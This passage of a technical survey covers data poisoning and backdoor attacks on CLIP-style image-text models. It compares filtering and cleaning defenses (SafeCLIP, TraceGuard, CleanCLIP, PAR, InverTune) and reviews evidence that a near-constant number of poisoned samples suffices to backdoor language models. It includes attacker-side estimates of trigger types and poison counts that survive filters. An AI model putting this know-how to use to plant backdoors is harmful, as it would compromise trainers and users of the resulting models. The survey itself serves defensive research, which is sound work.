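Zhang and colleagues object that at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP classifies more than 70% of the clean data as risky, and that this harms the model. SafeCLIP's developers themselves report an even larger risky set at the start of training, 89% on one million pairs at a poison rate of 0.05%. Even so, the CC3M results show no average loss of accuracy. They come from a 48-epoch run at low poison rates, though, so they do not rule out a loss in shorter runs or at higher poison rates.

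The groups also disagree about how long training takes. In Zhang's measurements, one epoch took 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP, 2 hours 7 minutes with OTCCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes with SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues found that a SafeCLIP epoch took no longer than an ordinary one, and a RoCLIP epoch only 6% longer. Zhang's group attributes SafeCLIP's slowness to training on both the original and the altered copies of the risky data. Different implementations of that step could explain much of the discrepancy between the groups' results.

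### Retests by other groups

These methods have performed much worse in other researchers' tests. *ToxicTextCLIP*, which introduced an attack that uses fluent captions, trained ResNet-50 models on one million CC3M pairs for 10 epochs. An older targeted attack succeeded 62.5% of the time without a defense, 33.3% against RoCLIP and 25% against SafeCLIP. *ToxicTextCLIP*'s own targeted attack succeeded 95.8% of the time without a defense, 70.8% against RoCLIP and 64.2% against SafeCLIP.

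The paper also put triggers in the text, so that adding a phrase to any search query would retrieve images of the target category. With a whole sentence as the trigger, a target image ranked first for 98.7% of queries without a defense, 91.2% with RoCLIP and 61.0% with SafeCLIP. The short schedule may have put SafeCLIP at a disadvantage, but not by letting in too much data, since its safe set should still have been small after 10 epochs. Some of the poisons had therefore probably ranked among the best-matched pairs.

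Li and colleagues retested three of the methods for their TraceGuard comparison, mostly on 100,000 CC3M pairs. Each cell shows the change in attack success and then the change in performance on clean data, both in percentage points relative to an undefended model.

| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Semantic Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | −15.4 / −14.9 | +75.0 / −51.4 | −7.7 / +3.6 |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.0 / −13.0 | −12.5 / −76.8 | 0.0 / +2.2 |
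| MM-Poison | −20.8 / −59.0 | −19.8 / −74.5 | +24.6 / +0.3 |
| BadCLIP | 0.0 / +25.5 | −0.1 / −2.6 | −19.0 / −23.5 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | −92.9 / −17.8 | −4.6 / −55.4 | +1.4 / −6.8 |
| BadCLIP++ | −85.4 / −5.2 | −64.4 / −25.2 | −27.0 / −23.6 |

SafeCLIP made the patch backdoor far more successful in this test, but the model had also lost much of its ordinary ability. Such a model may assign many images to the same category whether or not they carry a trigger, and the test probably used very few images. The set-up must also have differed from Yang's, because a model that loses 77 points on clean data must have scored at least 77% without the defense, far more than training from scratch on CC3M usually achieves. SafeCLIP's fixed settings may not carry over to a small corpus or a different starting model, which would still be a serious drawback for a trainer who doesn't know what attack to expect.

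The two retests disagree about RoCLIP. Li and colleagues found that it almost eliminated the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack succeeded against RoCLIP 70.8% of the time in the paper that introduced it. The two groups used corpora that differed tenfold in size, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement. Neither group tested OTCCLIP, so all the evidence for it still comes from its developers.

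## What these defenses cost and miss at a billion pairs

Researchers have tested most of these defenses on far smaller corpora than the ones trainers want to protect. The table shows the largest corpus in which researchers planted poisons to test each method.

| Defense | Largest corpus with planted poisons | How many times larger a billion pairs is |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection after a trial run | CC12M, at most 12 million pairs | at least 80 |
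| RoCLIP and SafeCLIP | CC3M, at most 3.3 million pairs | at least 300 |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million pairs | 1,000 |
| TraceGuard | 592,000 examples | 1,700 |

Trainers run CLIP-score filters on billions of pairs, but the published results at that size concern accuracy, not poisoning. Hash checks are the only method here certain to scale, because they treat each image separately, but they discard data. If images changed as often as they did in LAION-400M, a trainer who accepted only original files would lose about 430 million pairs out of a billion within five months.

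### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose an attacker controls 0.01% of a billion pairs, or 100,000 pairs, and the trainer applies a filter that matches TraceGuard's average performance. The filter removes 98.4% of the poisons and leaves 1,600. It also discards 5.4% of the clean pairs, about 54 million. Only one in 550 of the removed pairs is poisoned. Checking them all at five seconds per pair would take 75,000 hours.

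At a poison rate of 0.0001%, the corpus contains 1,000 poisoned pairs, and the filter misses 16 of them. It still discards 54 million clean pairs, so only about one in 55,000 removed pairs is poisoned.

These averages combine results that differ widely between attacks. Huang and colleagues report the false positive rate of their DAO detector at the threshold that catches 95% of the poisons. The table applies some of their rates, and TraceGuard's average, to the same hypothetical corpus with 100,000 poisons.

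| Detector and attack | False positive rate | Poisons left | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned share of removed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | 5.4% | 1,600 | 54 million | 0.18% |
| DAO, patch, ResNet-50 | 0.28% | 5,000 | 2.8 million | 3.3% |
| DAO, clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | 11.5% | 5,000 | 114 million | 0.08% |
| DAO, patch, ViT-B/16 | 30.3% | 5,000 | 303 million | 0.03% |

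A real trainer could not choose the 95% threshold, because finding it requires knowing which pairs are poisoned.

TraceGuard's average recall may not hold at these poison rates. In the resampling test described earlier, it found none of the BadCLIP++ poisons at any poison rate below 5%. One possible reason is the size of its first suspicious set, which contains at least 1% of the corpus. Here that means 10 million pairs, so 100,000 poisons could make up at most 1% of the set. TraceGuard follows a shared phrase to further poisons only if the phrase appears in a prescribed fraction of that set, and an attacker's phrase could easily be too rare to qualify. TraceGuard would then have to rely on a sharp drop in feature values near the top of a ranking, where a billion-pair corpus also has many unusual but unpoisoned pairs.

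The DAO detector handles low poison rates better, because the expected number of poisons in a random batch depends on the poison rate, not the size of the corpus. Its accuracy depends more on the type of data. For a patch trigger at a 0.01% poison rate, Huang's group measured an AUC of 99.9% on CC3M, 99.5% on CC12M and 93.8% on RedCaps, a collection of images and captions from Reddit. At an AUC of 93.8%, the average poison in a billion-pair corpus would rank behind about 62 million clean pairs.

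Yang and colleagues designed SafeCLIP for attackers who control up to 0.05% of the data in targeted poisoning and 0.15% in backdoor attacks, which would be 500,000 and 1.5 million poisons in a billion pairs. Huang's group tried targeted poisoning on CC3M at 0.01%, well within that range, and it succeeded against both SafeCLIP and RoCLIP, though the test used only one image. A patch backdoor at the same rate almost never worked against either method.

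Combining defenses can help with poisons a filter misses. After Huang and colleagues removed the top 10% of CC3M by DAO score, a backdoor triggered by a photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and an attack with several triggers and targets worked 15% of the time. Retraining on the same filtered data with an added self-supervised loss cut these rates to 0.3% and 0.2% and slightly raised clean accuracy.

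### Does an attack need a fixed share or a fixed number of poisons?

The 1,600 poisons left by the filter are too few to plant a backdoor that needs 0.01% of the training data, but more than enough if it needs only 300 pairs regardless of the size of the corpus.

The best evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

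The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the poison's smaller share of the data. To check this, the researchers trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the attack stayed about as strong.

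In a second experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data designed to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned examples.

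The image-text evidence is thinner and less consistent:

| Attack and dataset | Pairs | Poisons | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted, YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Targeted, LAION-400M | 408 million | 1,000 per target | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Patch, CC3M (Carlini and Terzis) | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Patch, CC3M (Bansal and colleagues) | 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 95% |

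The results for targeted attacks do not fit the idea that a fixed number of poisons works equally well at any dataset size. Fifteen poisons in the larger YFCC dataset worked less often than three in CC3M, although each rate comes from only 32 models. The LAION-400M experiment tested only one poison count, so it does not settle the question. For backdoors, the best evidence is still the dilution test by Carlini and Terzis, in which adding clean data weakened an attack with 75 poisons but not one with 300. To save computing time, they measured how similar the embeddings of triggered images became instead of counting successful attacks.

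Their results suggest a threshold that depends on the trigger. With 75 poisons, a patch always placed in the same corner planted a backdoor, but a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above 300 poisons, random positions worked better. *ToxicTextCLIP* also tested larger datasets but kept the poison rate fixed, so the number of poisons grew with the data and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

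The number of passes through the data complicates any comparison with language models. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, so their models saw 300 poisoned pairs 9,000 times in total, compared with 300 times in a single pass. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data for an attack to succeed. If this also holds for CLIP, an attacker would need more poisoned pairs when the trainer makes fewer passes. Nobody has published a test of this at a billion pairs.

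A fixed number of poisons would also help the defender. If the attacker planted 300, a filter with 98.4% recall would leave about five, probably too few for a patch backdoor. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 18,750 pairs so that about 300 remained, assuming the filter missed them at random. Those 18,750 pairs would still make up only about 0.002% of a billion-pair corpus.

### Computing costs

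TraceGuard needs the nearest neighbours of every image and every caption. Comparing all images in a billion-pair corpus with each other would take about 500 quadrillion comparisons, and comparing all captions would take as many again. For corpora above 30,000 examples, Li and colleagues therefore use an approximate search method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each vector to some nearby ones and searches by following those links. This means it examines only a small part of the corpus, but it can miss true neighbours.

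The largest corpus timed had 592,000 examples, and the measured stages took between three and four hours on a machine with six H100 GPUs. If time scaled in proportion to corpus size, a billion pairs would take that machine 220 to 280 days. Encoding is easy to spread over many machines, but the neighbour search is harder to divide because the embeddings alone would fill about 2 terabytes, even at two bytes per number.

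A trainer could split the corpus into a thousand random parts and filter each one separately. With 100,000 poisons, each part would contain about 100, so shared patterns could still be visible. But if there were only 300, most parts would contain one or none, and TraceGuard would have no repeated pattern to find.

Huang's detector requires a trial run, which takes a lot of compute if it copies the original schedule. Each run on CC12M took about 400 GPU-hours. At the speed of the CC3M runs, 30 epochs on a billion pairs would take about 43,000 GPU-hours, and a single epoch about 1,450. Scanning the corpus afterwards would add roughly 430 GPU-hours. Huang's group suggests using a ResNet-50 for the trial run whatever the final encoder is, so the trial could take much less compute than training a large final model.

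Training the trial model for a single pass would reduce the compute enough to make the detector practical, but the detector would work only if the model learned the backdoor in that pass. *ToxicTextCLIP*'s targeted attack reached 50% success by the second epoch on a million pairs, which suggests that a short run can be enough for some attacks. The detector's published results all come from longer runs.

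### Methods that need many passes

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP all change what they do from one epoch to the next. This suits training runs like that of OpenAI's original CLIP, which went through its 400 million pairs 32 times. DataComp's largest track fixes the training budget at 12.8 billion samples, so training on the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs uses each pair once, and training on the best-scoring 30% uses each pair a little more than three times.

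RoCLIP and OTCCLIP alternate between ordinary and exchanged captions across epochs, so they could not follow their schedules in a single pass over the data. SafeCLIP needs six epochs of preparation before its main training starts. On a billion pairs, a budget of 12.8 billion samples would leave about seven epochs for that main training. If the safe set started at 18% of the corpus, as on CC3M, and grew by one percentage point per epoch, it would end at about 25%. The other roughly 750 million pairs would never be trained with the full CLIP loss.

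Trainers could count batches instead of epochs and enlarge the safe set faster. This would change the balance SafeCLIP's developers tuned, and the method already filters much worse after one extra slow pass.

### What happens to rare subjects and languages

Discarding too much data often barely changes scores on standard tests. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% of a CC3M corpus containing a patch backdoor, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%, while the average over seven test sets rose from 21.7% to 22.1%. This is partly because the detector also removes CC3M's useless placeholder images. These test sets mostly cover common objects, so they would not show whether the model had lost the ability to recognize rarer ones.

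Outlier detectors are especially likely to flag rare subjects by mistake. Suppose a billion-pair corpus contains 2,000 photographs of one endangered bird. In a random batch of 2,048 images, the size Huang's group used, a photograph of this bird has a 0.4% chance of appearing with another of the same species. It will probably lie close to pictures of other birds, which lowers its outlier score. An unusual craft or an uncommon kind of medical scan may have no similar images in the batch to lower its score.

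TraceGuard's error rate varies within a dataset as well as between datasets. On clean CC3M data, it removed 5% of all pairs but 43% of those with extreme values on at least three of its six features. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from an earlier audit of LAION-400M that filters applied without careful attention to context are likely to erase the experiences of marginalized people.

Languages other than English may lose data in the same way, although none of these experiments measured removal by language. TraceGuard's default encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained mainly on English captions. If it represents Thai captions poorly, for example, an accurate Thai caption may seem unrelated to its image and to the captions of similar images. Ranking pairs within each language would limit the loss for any one language, but the filter would then also remove data from languages with no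 poisoned pairs.

Trainers can still use the suspicious pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a method such as SafeCLIP, which trains on the images and captions of risky pairs separately. The model would still learn what the endangered bird looks like but would not learn the bird's name from those pairs.

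## Cleaning a backdoored encoder by fine-tuning on trusted data

A user who downloads a checkpoint can't filter its training data, but can try to remove a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning the model on a small set of trusted image-text pairs.

Fine-tuning on trusted data takes far less computation than pretraining. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) cleaned backdoored copies of OpenAI's CLIP with ten passes over 250,000 pairs, whereas pretraining took 32 passes over 400 million pairs. Each of their training steps takes about 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary one, so the procedure needs roughly 3,400 times less computation than pretraining did. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the original corpus.

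In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless prefer to remove backdoors during training because they consider cleaning afterwards resource-intensive and problematic. They study contrastive learning in general. For CLIP, cleaning takes few resources compared with pretraining, but the experiments support their doubts about how well it works.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

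Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the usual contrastive loss barely affects a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. After ten epochs of this fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs from the same dataset, the patch backdoor still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

Clean images never contain the trigger, so nothing in the training pushes the encoder to change its response to it.

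### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which trains each encoder separately. Their method, CleanCLIP, minimizes

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{SS}}$$

The self-supervised loss $L_{\text{SS}}$ resembles the one SafeCLIP uses to train each encoder alone, but without the pool of nearest neighbours:

$$L_{\text{SS}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

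Here $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of altered copies of image $j$ and caption $j$. AutoAugment distorts and recolours the images, and EDA makes small changes to the captions' wording. Because $L_{\text{SS}}$ never compares an image with a caption, Bansal and colleagues expect it to weaken the false link between the trigger and the target caption. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 by default.

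The table gives the attack success rate and then the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, after fine-tuning with each loss alone and with both.

| Trigger | No cleaning | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9 / 19.1 | 99.8 / 18.5 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 10.5 / 18.1 |
| Blended | 99.5 / 18.3 | 99.0 / 17.8 | 0.5 / 11.1 | 9.8 / 18.1 |
| WaNet | 99.2 / 18.8 | 98.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 12.8 | 0.1 / 18.7 |
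| Label-consistent | 83.6 / 19.3 | 70.1 / 18.4 | 0.9 / 13.4 | 11.1 / 19.0 |

Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone removes the backdoor, but it also damages the match between images and captions and reduces the model's accuracy by about a third. Adding the contrastive loss preserves that match but leaves a backdoor that still works about one time in ten for three of the four triggers.

CleanCLIP also moved the embeddings of triggered images back towards those of their clean originals. Bansal and colleagues report that it reduced the average squared distance between the two from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a clean model, while ordinary fine-tuning only reduced it to 1.58. Embeddings at right angles have a squared distance of 2.

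CleanCLIP was less effective on the group's backdoored copy of OpenAI's released model. With 250,000 clean pairs, it reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

A user who only needs a classifier for a fixed set of categories has a simpler option. Bansal's group fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images. This cut the success rate of all four attacks to below 0.2%, with an accuracy of about 41%. With 5,000 images, the attacks still failed, but accuracy was only 13%. The group suspects that fine-tuning erases much of what the encoder learned in pretraining, including the backdoor. The resulting classifier can no longer match images with arbitrary text, and that ability is the main reason to use CLIP.

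### Triggers unlike the augmentations

CleanCLIP works even though its trusted images don't contain the trigger either. Singh and colleagues argue that its success depends on the augmentations. If an augmented copy differs from its original in much the same way as a triggered image differs from its clean version, the encoder learns to ignore that kind of difference, including the trigger. A trigger unlike any of the augmentations should survive fine-tuning.

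To test this, they replaced the random noise in the usual patch and Blended triggers with regular patterns:

- a 16-by-16-pixel patch of brightly coloured stripes, each one pixel wide
- the same kind of stripes over the whole image at 3% opacity
- low-contrast triangles over the whole image at 15% opacity
- the word "Watermarked" in red at 50% opacity

CleanCLIP removed backdoors triggered by stripes or a watermark far less reliably than those triggered by noise. On a ResNet-50 model, full-image stripes still succeeded 61.8% of the time after cleaning, compared with 19.5% for full-image noise. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations reduced the success rate to 0.1% for stripes, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the watermark. CleanCLIP therefore seems to need augmentations that resemble the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

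Increasing the weight of the self-supervised loss didn't help against the striped patch either. Singh's group tried weights as high as 1,000, and the attack's success rate stayed roughly constant while accuracy fell. Bansal and colleagues had found that higher weights, up to 8, steadily reduced the success of attacks using blended noise.

The argument explains the result for stripes better than the result for noise. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP copes with noise because its augmentations probably include noise, but AutoAugment's standard operations distort and recolour images without adding noise.

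### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

Singh and colleagues' own method, PAR (Perturb and Recover), keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and rewards the new model for giving clean inputs different embeddings. Let $I_j^P$ and $T_j^P$ be the frozen model's embeddings of image $j$ and caption $j$. The average squared distances from the new embeddings are

$$S_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|I_j-I_j^P\|^2,\qquad S_T=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|T_j-T_j^P\|^2$$

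and the loss is

$$L_{\text{PAR}}=L_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac12\Big(\mathbf 1\{S_I\le\delta\}\,S_I+\mathbf 1\{S_T\le\delta\}\,S_T\Big)$$

At first, training pushes both encoders away from the poisoned model, and the contrastive loss rises sharply. Once an encoder's distance from the poisoned model exceeds the threshold $\delta$, its term drops out of the loss. When both terms are gone, only the contrastive loss remains, and the model recovers its ability to match images with captions. If an encoder's embeddings drift back within $\delta$ of the old ones, its term returns.

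The usual threshold is 2.15, which corresponds to an average angle of about 94 degrees between the old and new embeddings. Individually, the new embeddings are thus almost unrelated to the old ones. The model can still work, because CLIP only uses the angles between image and caption embeddings, and these can stay the same if both encoders move together.

PAR doesn't require guessing the trigger, because it computes distances only on clean inputs. But its loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will disappear. For example, reversing the sign of every image and text embedding would move them as far as possible from the poisoned model's embeddings, to a squared distance of 4, but leave all image-caption similarities unchanged, including those of triggered images. PAR relies on training not reaching such a solution, so only experiments can show whether it works.

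Singh and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP models by training them for five epochs on 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. They then cleaned the models by fine-tuning them on 250,000 other CC3M pairs. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet in percent.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, no cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32, no cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
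| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Blended noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Blended triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Watermark text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | 95.0 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

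PAR did better than CleanCLIP in every row, and both methods lowered clean accuracy by roughly three to five points. After PAR, the striped patch still worked about half the time. On ViT-B/32, raising the threshold to 2.3 only reduced that rate from 50.1% to 40.6%, while accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.3%.

A backdoor can also still affect caption retrieval when its success rate on ImageNet is low. After PAR had cleaned the triangle trigger from ViT-B/32, the model assigned only 15.9% of triggered ImageNet images to the target category. But when it retrieved captions for triggered COCO images, the top five results included a target caption 91.5% of the time.

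PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule and image augmentations as well as its loss. It starts with a high learning rate, and when it used CleanCLIP's schedule instead, the success rate of the blended-stripes trigger rose from 0.1% to 25.4%. PAR also adds random noise to some training images and cuts small patches out of others. The trigger succeeded 18.7% of the time with the cut-outs alone, but only 0.2% with the noise alone. Noise can easily obscure a pattern at 3% opacity, so PAR may also depend somewhat on how its augmentations relate to the trigger.

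The choice of settings matters just as much for CleanCLIP. Raising its learning rate by half cut the striped patch's success rate from 62.3% to 16.8% and lowered accuracy by three points. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that CleanCLIP cleans by moving the weights away from the poisoned model, not through its self-supervised loss. With their settings, BadCLIP's success rate after CleanCLIP was 40.1%, compared with 89.6% under the settings from the paper that introduced BadCLIP, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Poor tuning by critics can therefore make a cleaning method look much weaker than it is.

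### Larger encoders and SigLIP

Singh and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, and a model trained with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that evaluates each image-caption combination separately. The table gives attack success and accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

| Model and trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, striped patch | 100.0 / 73.5 | 84.5 / 68.7 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
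| ViT-L/14, watermark text | 99.3 / 73.7 | 83.4 / 68.9 | 17.0 / 65.2 |
| SigLIP, striped patch | 99.8 / 74.8 | 56.8 / 70.2 | 36.6 / 70.1 |
| SigLIP, watermark text | 99.4 / 74.7 | 87.6 / 68.4 | 30.9 / 69.3 |

PAR removed more of each backdoor than CleanCLIP, but on ViT-L/14 it lowered accuracy by about eight points, compared with five for CleanCLIP. On SigLIP, PAR's larger loss was in caption search on COCO, where the score fell from 85% to about 73% with PAR and to 80% with CleanCLIP. The group had to use a higher threshold for SigLIP, 3.4, and did not tune it.

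These models were pretrained on very large corpora, and the attackers added the backdoors in a few epochs of further training. A backdoor learned during pretraining might be harder to remove. Singh's group tested PAR on a model backdoored during pretraining on a million CC3M pairs, and the success rate of a Blended trigger fell from 91.3% to 0%. However, the model's accuracy was only about 6%.

In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) also try to clean downloaded models with lightweight fine-tuning, but they use captions with small changes in meaning ("counterfactual semantic augmentation"). Singh and colleagues left CleanerCLIP out of their comparison because its code was not available, so they don't show how well it works against the regular patterns.

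### How the original training affects cleaning

Some developers add a self-supervised loss during pretraining to make the model more accurate. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that the added loss also makes backdoors harder to remove with CleanCLIP. They poisoned 0.05% of the training pairs and cleaned each model with 100,000 pairs, trying at least eight learning rates. They then looked for the most accurate checkpoint with an attack success rate of 5% or less. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the model before cleaning to that checkpoint.

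| Backdoored model | Contrastive loss only | With added self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, further trained on 6 million pairs | −17% | −33% |
| Label-consistent patch, trained from scratch | +10% | −16% |

The models in each ResNet-50 row started with similar accuracy, so starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Verma and colleagues tried several ways to improve the cleaning, including twice as much data, five times as many epochs, a larger weight on the self-supervised loss, and random changes to the model's parameters before fine-tuning. None removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

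Choosing the best checkpoint also requires knowing the attack success rate, which a real defender can't measure without the trigger. This limitation hardly mattered for ResNet-50 models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, because longer cleaning led steadily to high accuracy and a weak backdoor. With the added loss, the best checkpoint came partway through cleaning, and further training could lower accuracy and strengthen the backdoor again.

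Verma and colleagues advise developers to pretrain with the contrastive loss alone, so that they can clean the model later. The advice helps less with the vision transformer, which lost 30% of its accuracy even when pretrained with that loss alone. It is also in tension with results from earlier stages of defense. SafeCLIP relies on self-supervised losses to keep the model from learning poisoned pairs, and Huang and colleagues found that adding one after filtering weakened the remaining backdoors. In Bansal's experiments, a self-supervised loss during pretraining stopped the label-consistent attack but left the other three with success rates of at least 88%. Such a loss may help when few poisons remain, yet make cleaning harder once the model has learned a backdoor. A user who downloads a checkpoint cannot choose its pretraining loss, and PAR's tests did not cover models pretrained with a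 self-supervised loss.

### How much trusted data cleaning needs

The amount of clean data needed depends on the trigger. With 10,000 pairs, CleanCLIP cut WaNet's success rate to 0.2%, but the patch backdoor still worked 53% of the time. The patch's success rate was 50% with 50,000 pairs and 10% with 100,000. PAR shows a similar pattern. With 50,000 pairs, blended stripes still worked 13.4% of the time and the striped patch 76.8%. With 250,000 pairs, those rates fell to 0.1% and 42.4%. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, object that fine-tuning the whole model often lowers accuracy, particularly when clean data is scarce. They tune prompts for each class instead.

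A few poisoned pairs in the trusted set can undo much of the cleaning. When Verma and colleagues put five among the 100,000 trusted pairs, models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone kept their accuracy only when the attack still succeeded 30% to 50% of the time. For the CC3M model pretrained with the added self-supervised loss, the success rate never fell below 90%. PAR tolerated contamination better in a different test, with 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000. The attack using blended stripes as its trigger succeeded 10.7% of the time, up from 0.1% with clean data, and accuracy was about three points lower.

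A random sample of the training corpus is therefore not safe enough. At a poison rate of 0.01%, 100,000 pairs would contain ten poisoned pairs on average. But a trainer who needs so few pairs can filter very strictly, since discarding most of a billion-pair corpus would still leave plenty. People could even check the set by hand, which would take about 140 hours at five seconds per pair. Reviewers would notice a street scene with a caption about bananas, but they could easily miss a faint trigger on an image whose caption fits.

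Bansal and colleagues planted the poisons, so they knew that their cleaning set from CC3M didn't contain the trigger. A real defender wouldn't know this. Data from a separate source is less likely to contain the same trigger, and they also tried cleaning with 100,000 pairs from COCO or from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned web photographs. Attack success averaged 9.8% with COCO and 6.9% with SBU, but accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%, probably because these captions differ from those in CC3M. Results also varied by trigger. With COCO, the patch trigger still worked 29% of the time and the Blended trigger never did, while with SBU the rates were 2.5% and 20%.

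Synthetic pairs avoid collecting web data for the cleaning set. Singh and colleagues used SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model, to clean ViT-B/32 with PAR:

| Trigger | Cleaning data | Attack success | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 CC3M pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% |
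| Watermark text | 250,000 CC3M pairs | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| Watermark text | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 5.9% | 49.5% |
| Watermark text | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 5.2% | 49.3% |

Synthetic data removed more of the backdoor but lowered ImageNet accuracy by four to seven points more. It did not reduce performance on COCO caption search. A defender who uses synthetic data has to trust the image generator, which was also trained on image-text pairs from the web. However, the generated images would undermine the cleaning only if they contained the encoder's trigger.

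Cleaning can reduce a model's accuracy whether or not it has a backdoor, even when the trusted data is perfectly clean. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to OpenAI's unpoisoned ResNet-50 model, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.6% to 54.3%.

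## Cleaning that first searches for the backdoor

CleanCLIP and PAR never train on the trigger, so they change the model's response to it only indirectly. Newer methods first search for small image changes that move the encoder's output unusually far. A backdoored encoder has learned to respond this way to the trigger, so the search often finds the backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender then trains the encoder to stop responding to those changes.

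### InverTune: finding the target and rebuilding the trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, begin by identifying the attacker's target. They optimize a single patch that makes the model misclassify any image it covers part of. As Sun and colleagues write it, the search looks for the patch $r$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{k\neq y}\text{sim}(I_r,T_k)-\text{sim}(I_r,T_y)\Big]$$

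Here $I_r$ is the embedding of image $x$ with the patch, $T_y$ is the embedding of its correct category name, and $T_k$ is that of any other category. The patch is free to push images towards any wrong category, but in a backdoored model it tends to push them towards the attacker's. InverTune therefore selects the category whose share of the predictions rises most:

$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

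With a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "mushroom", the patch raised the number of ImageNet test images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. "Mushroom" also gained more images than any other class under the other five attacks. Under WaNet, its share of images rose only 0.39 percentage points more than that of "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Under BadEncoder, which tampers with the image encoder directly, its share rose by only 4.2 points.

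The candidate targets are the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Sun and colleagues argue that a target outside this list would show up as a similar category within it. But the four targets they tested (mushroom, banana, lemon and ski) are all ImageNet categories. A backdoor aimed at a particular person or brand might have no close match.

The second step reconstructs a working substitute for the trigger. InverTune optimizes a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

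$$\tilde x=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

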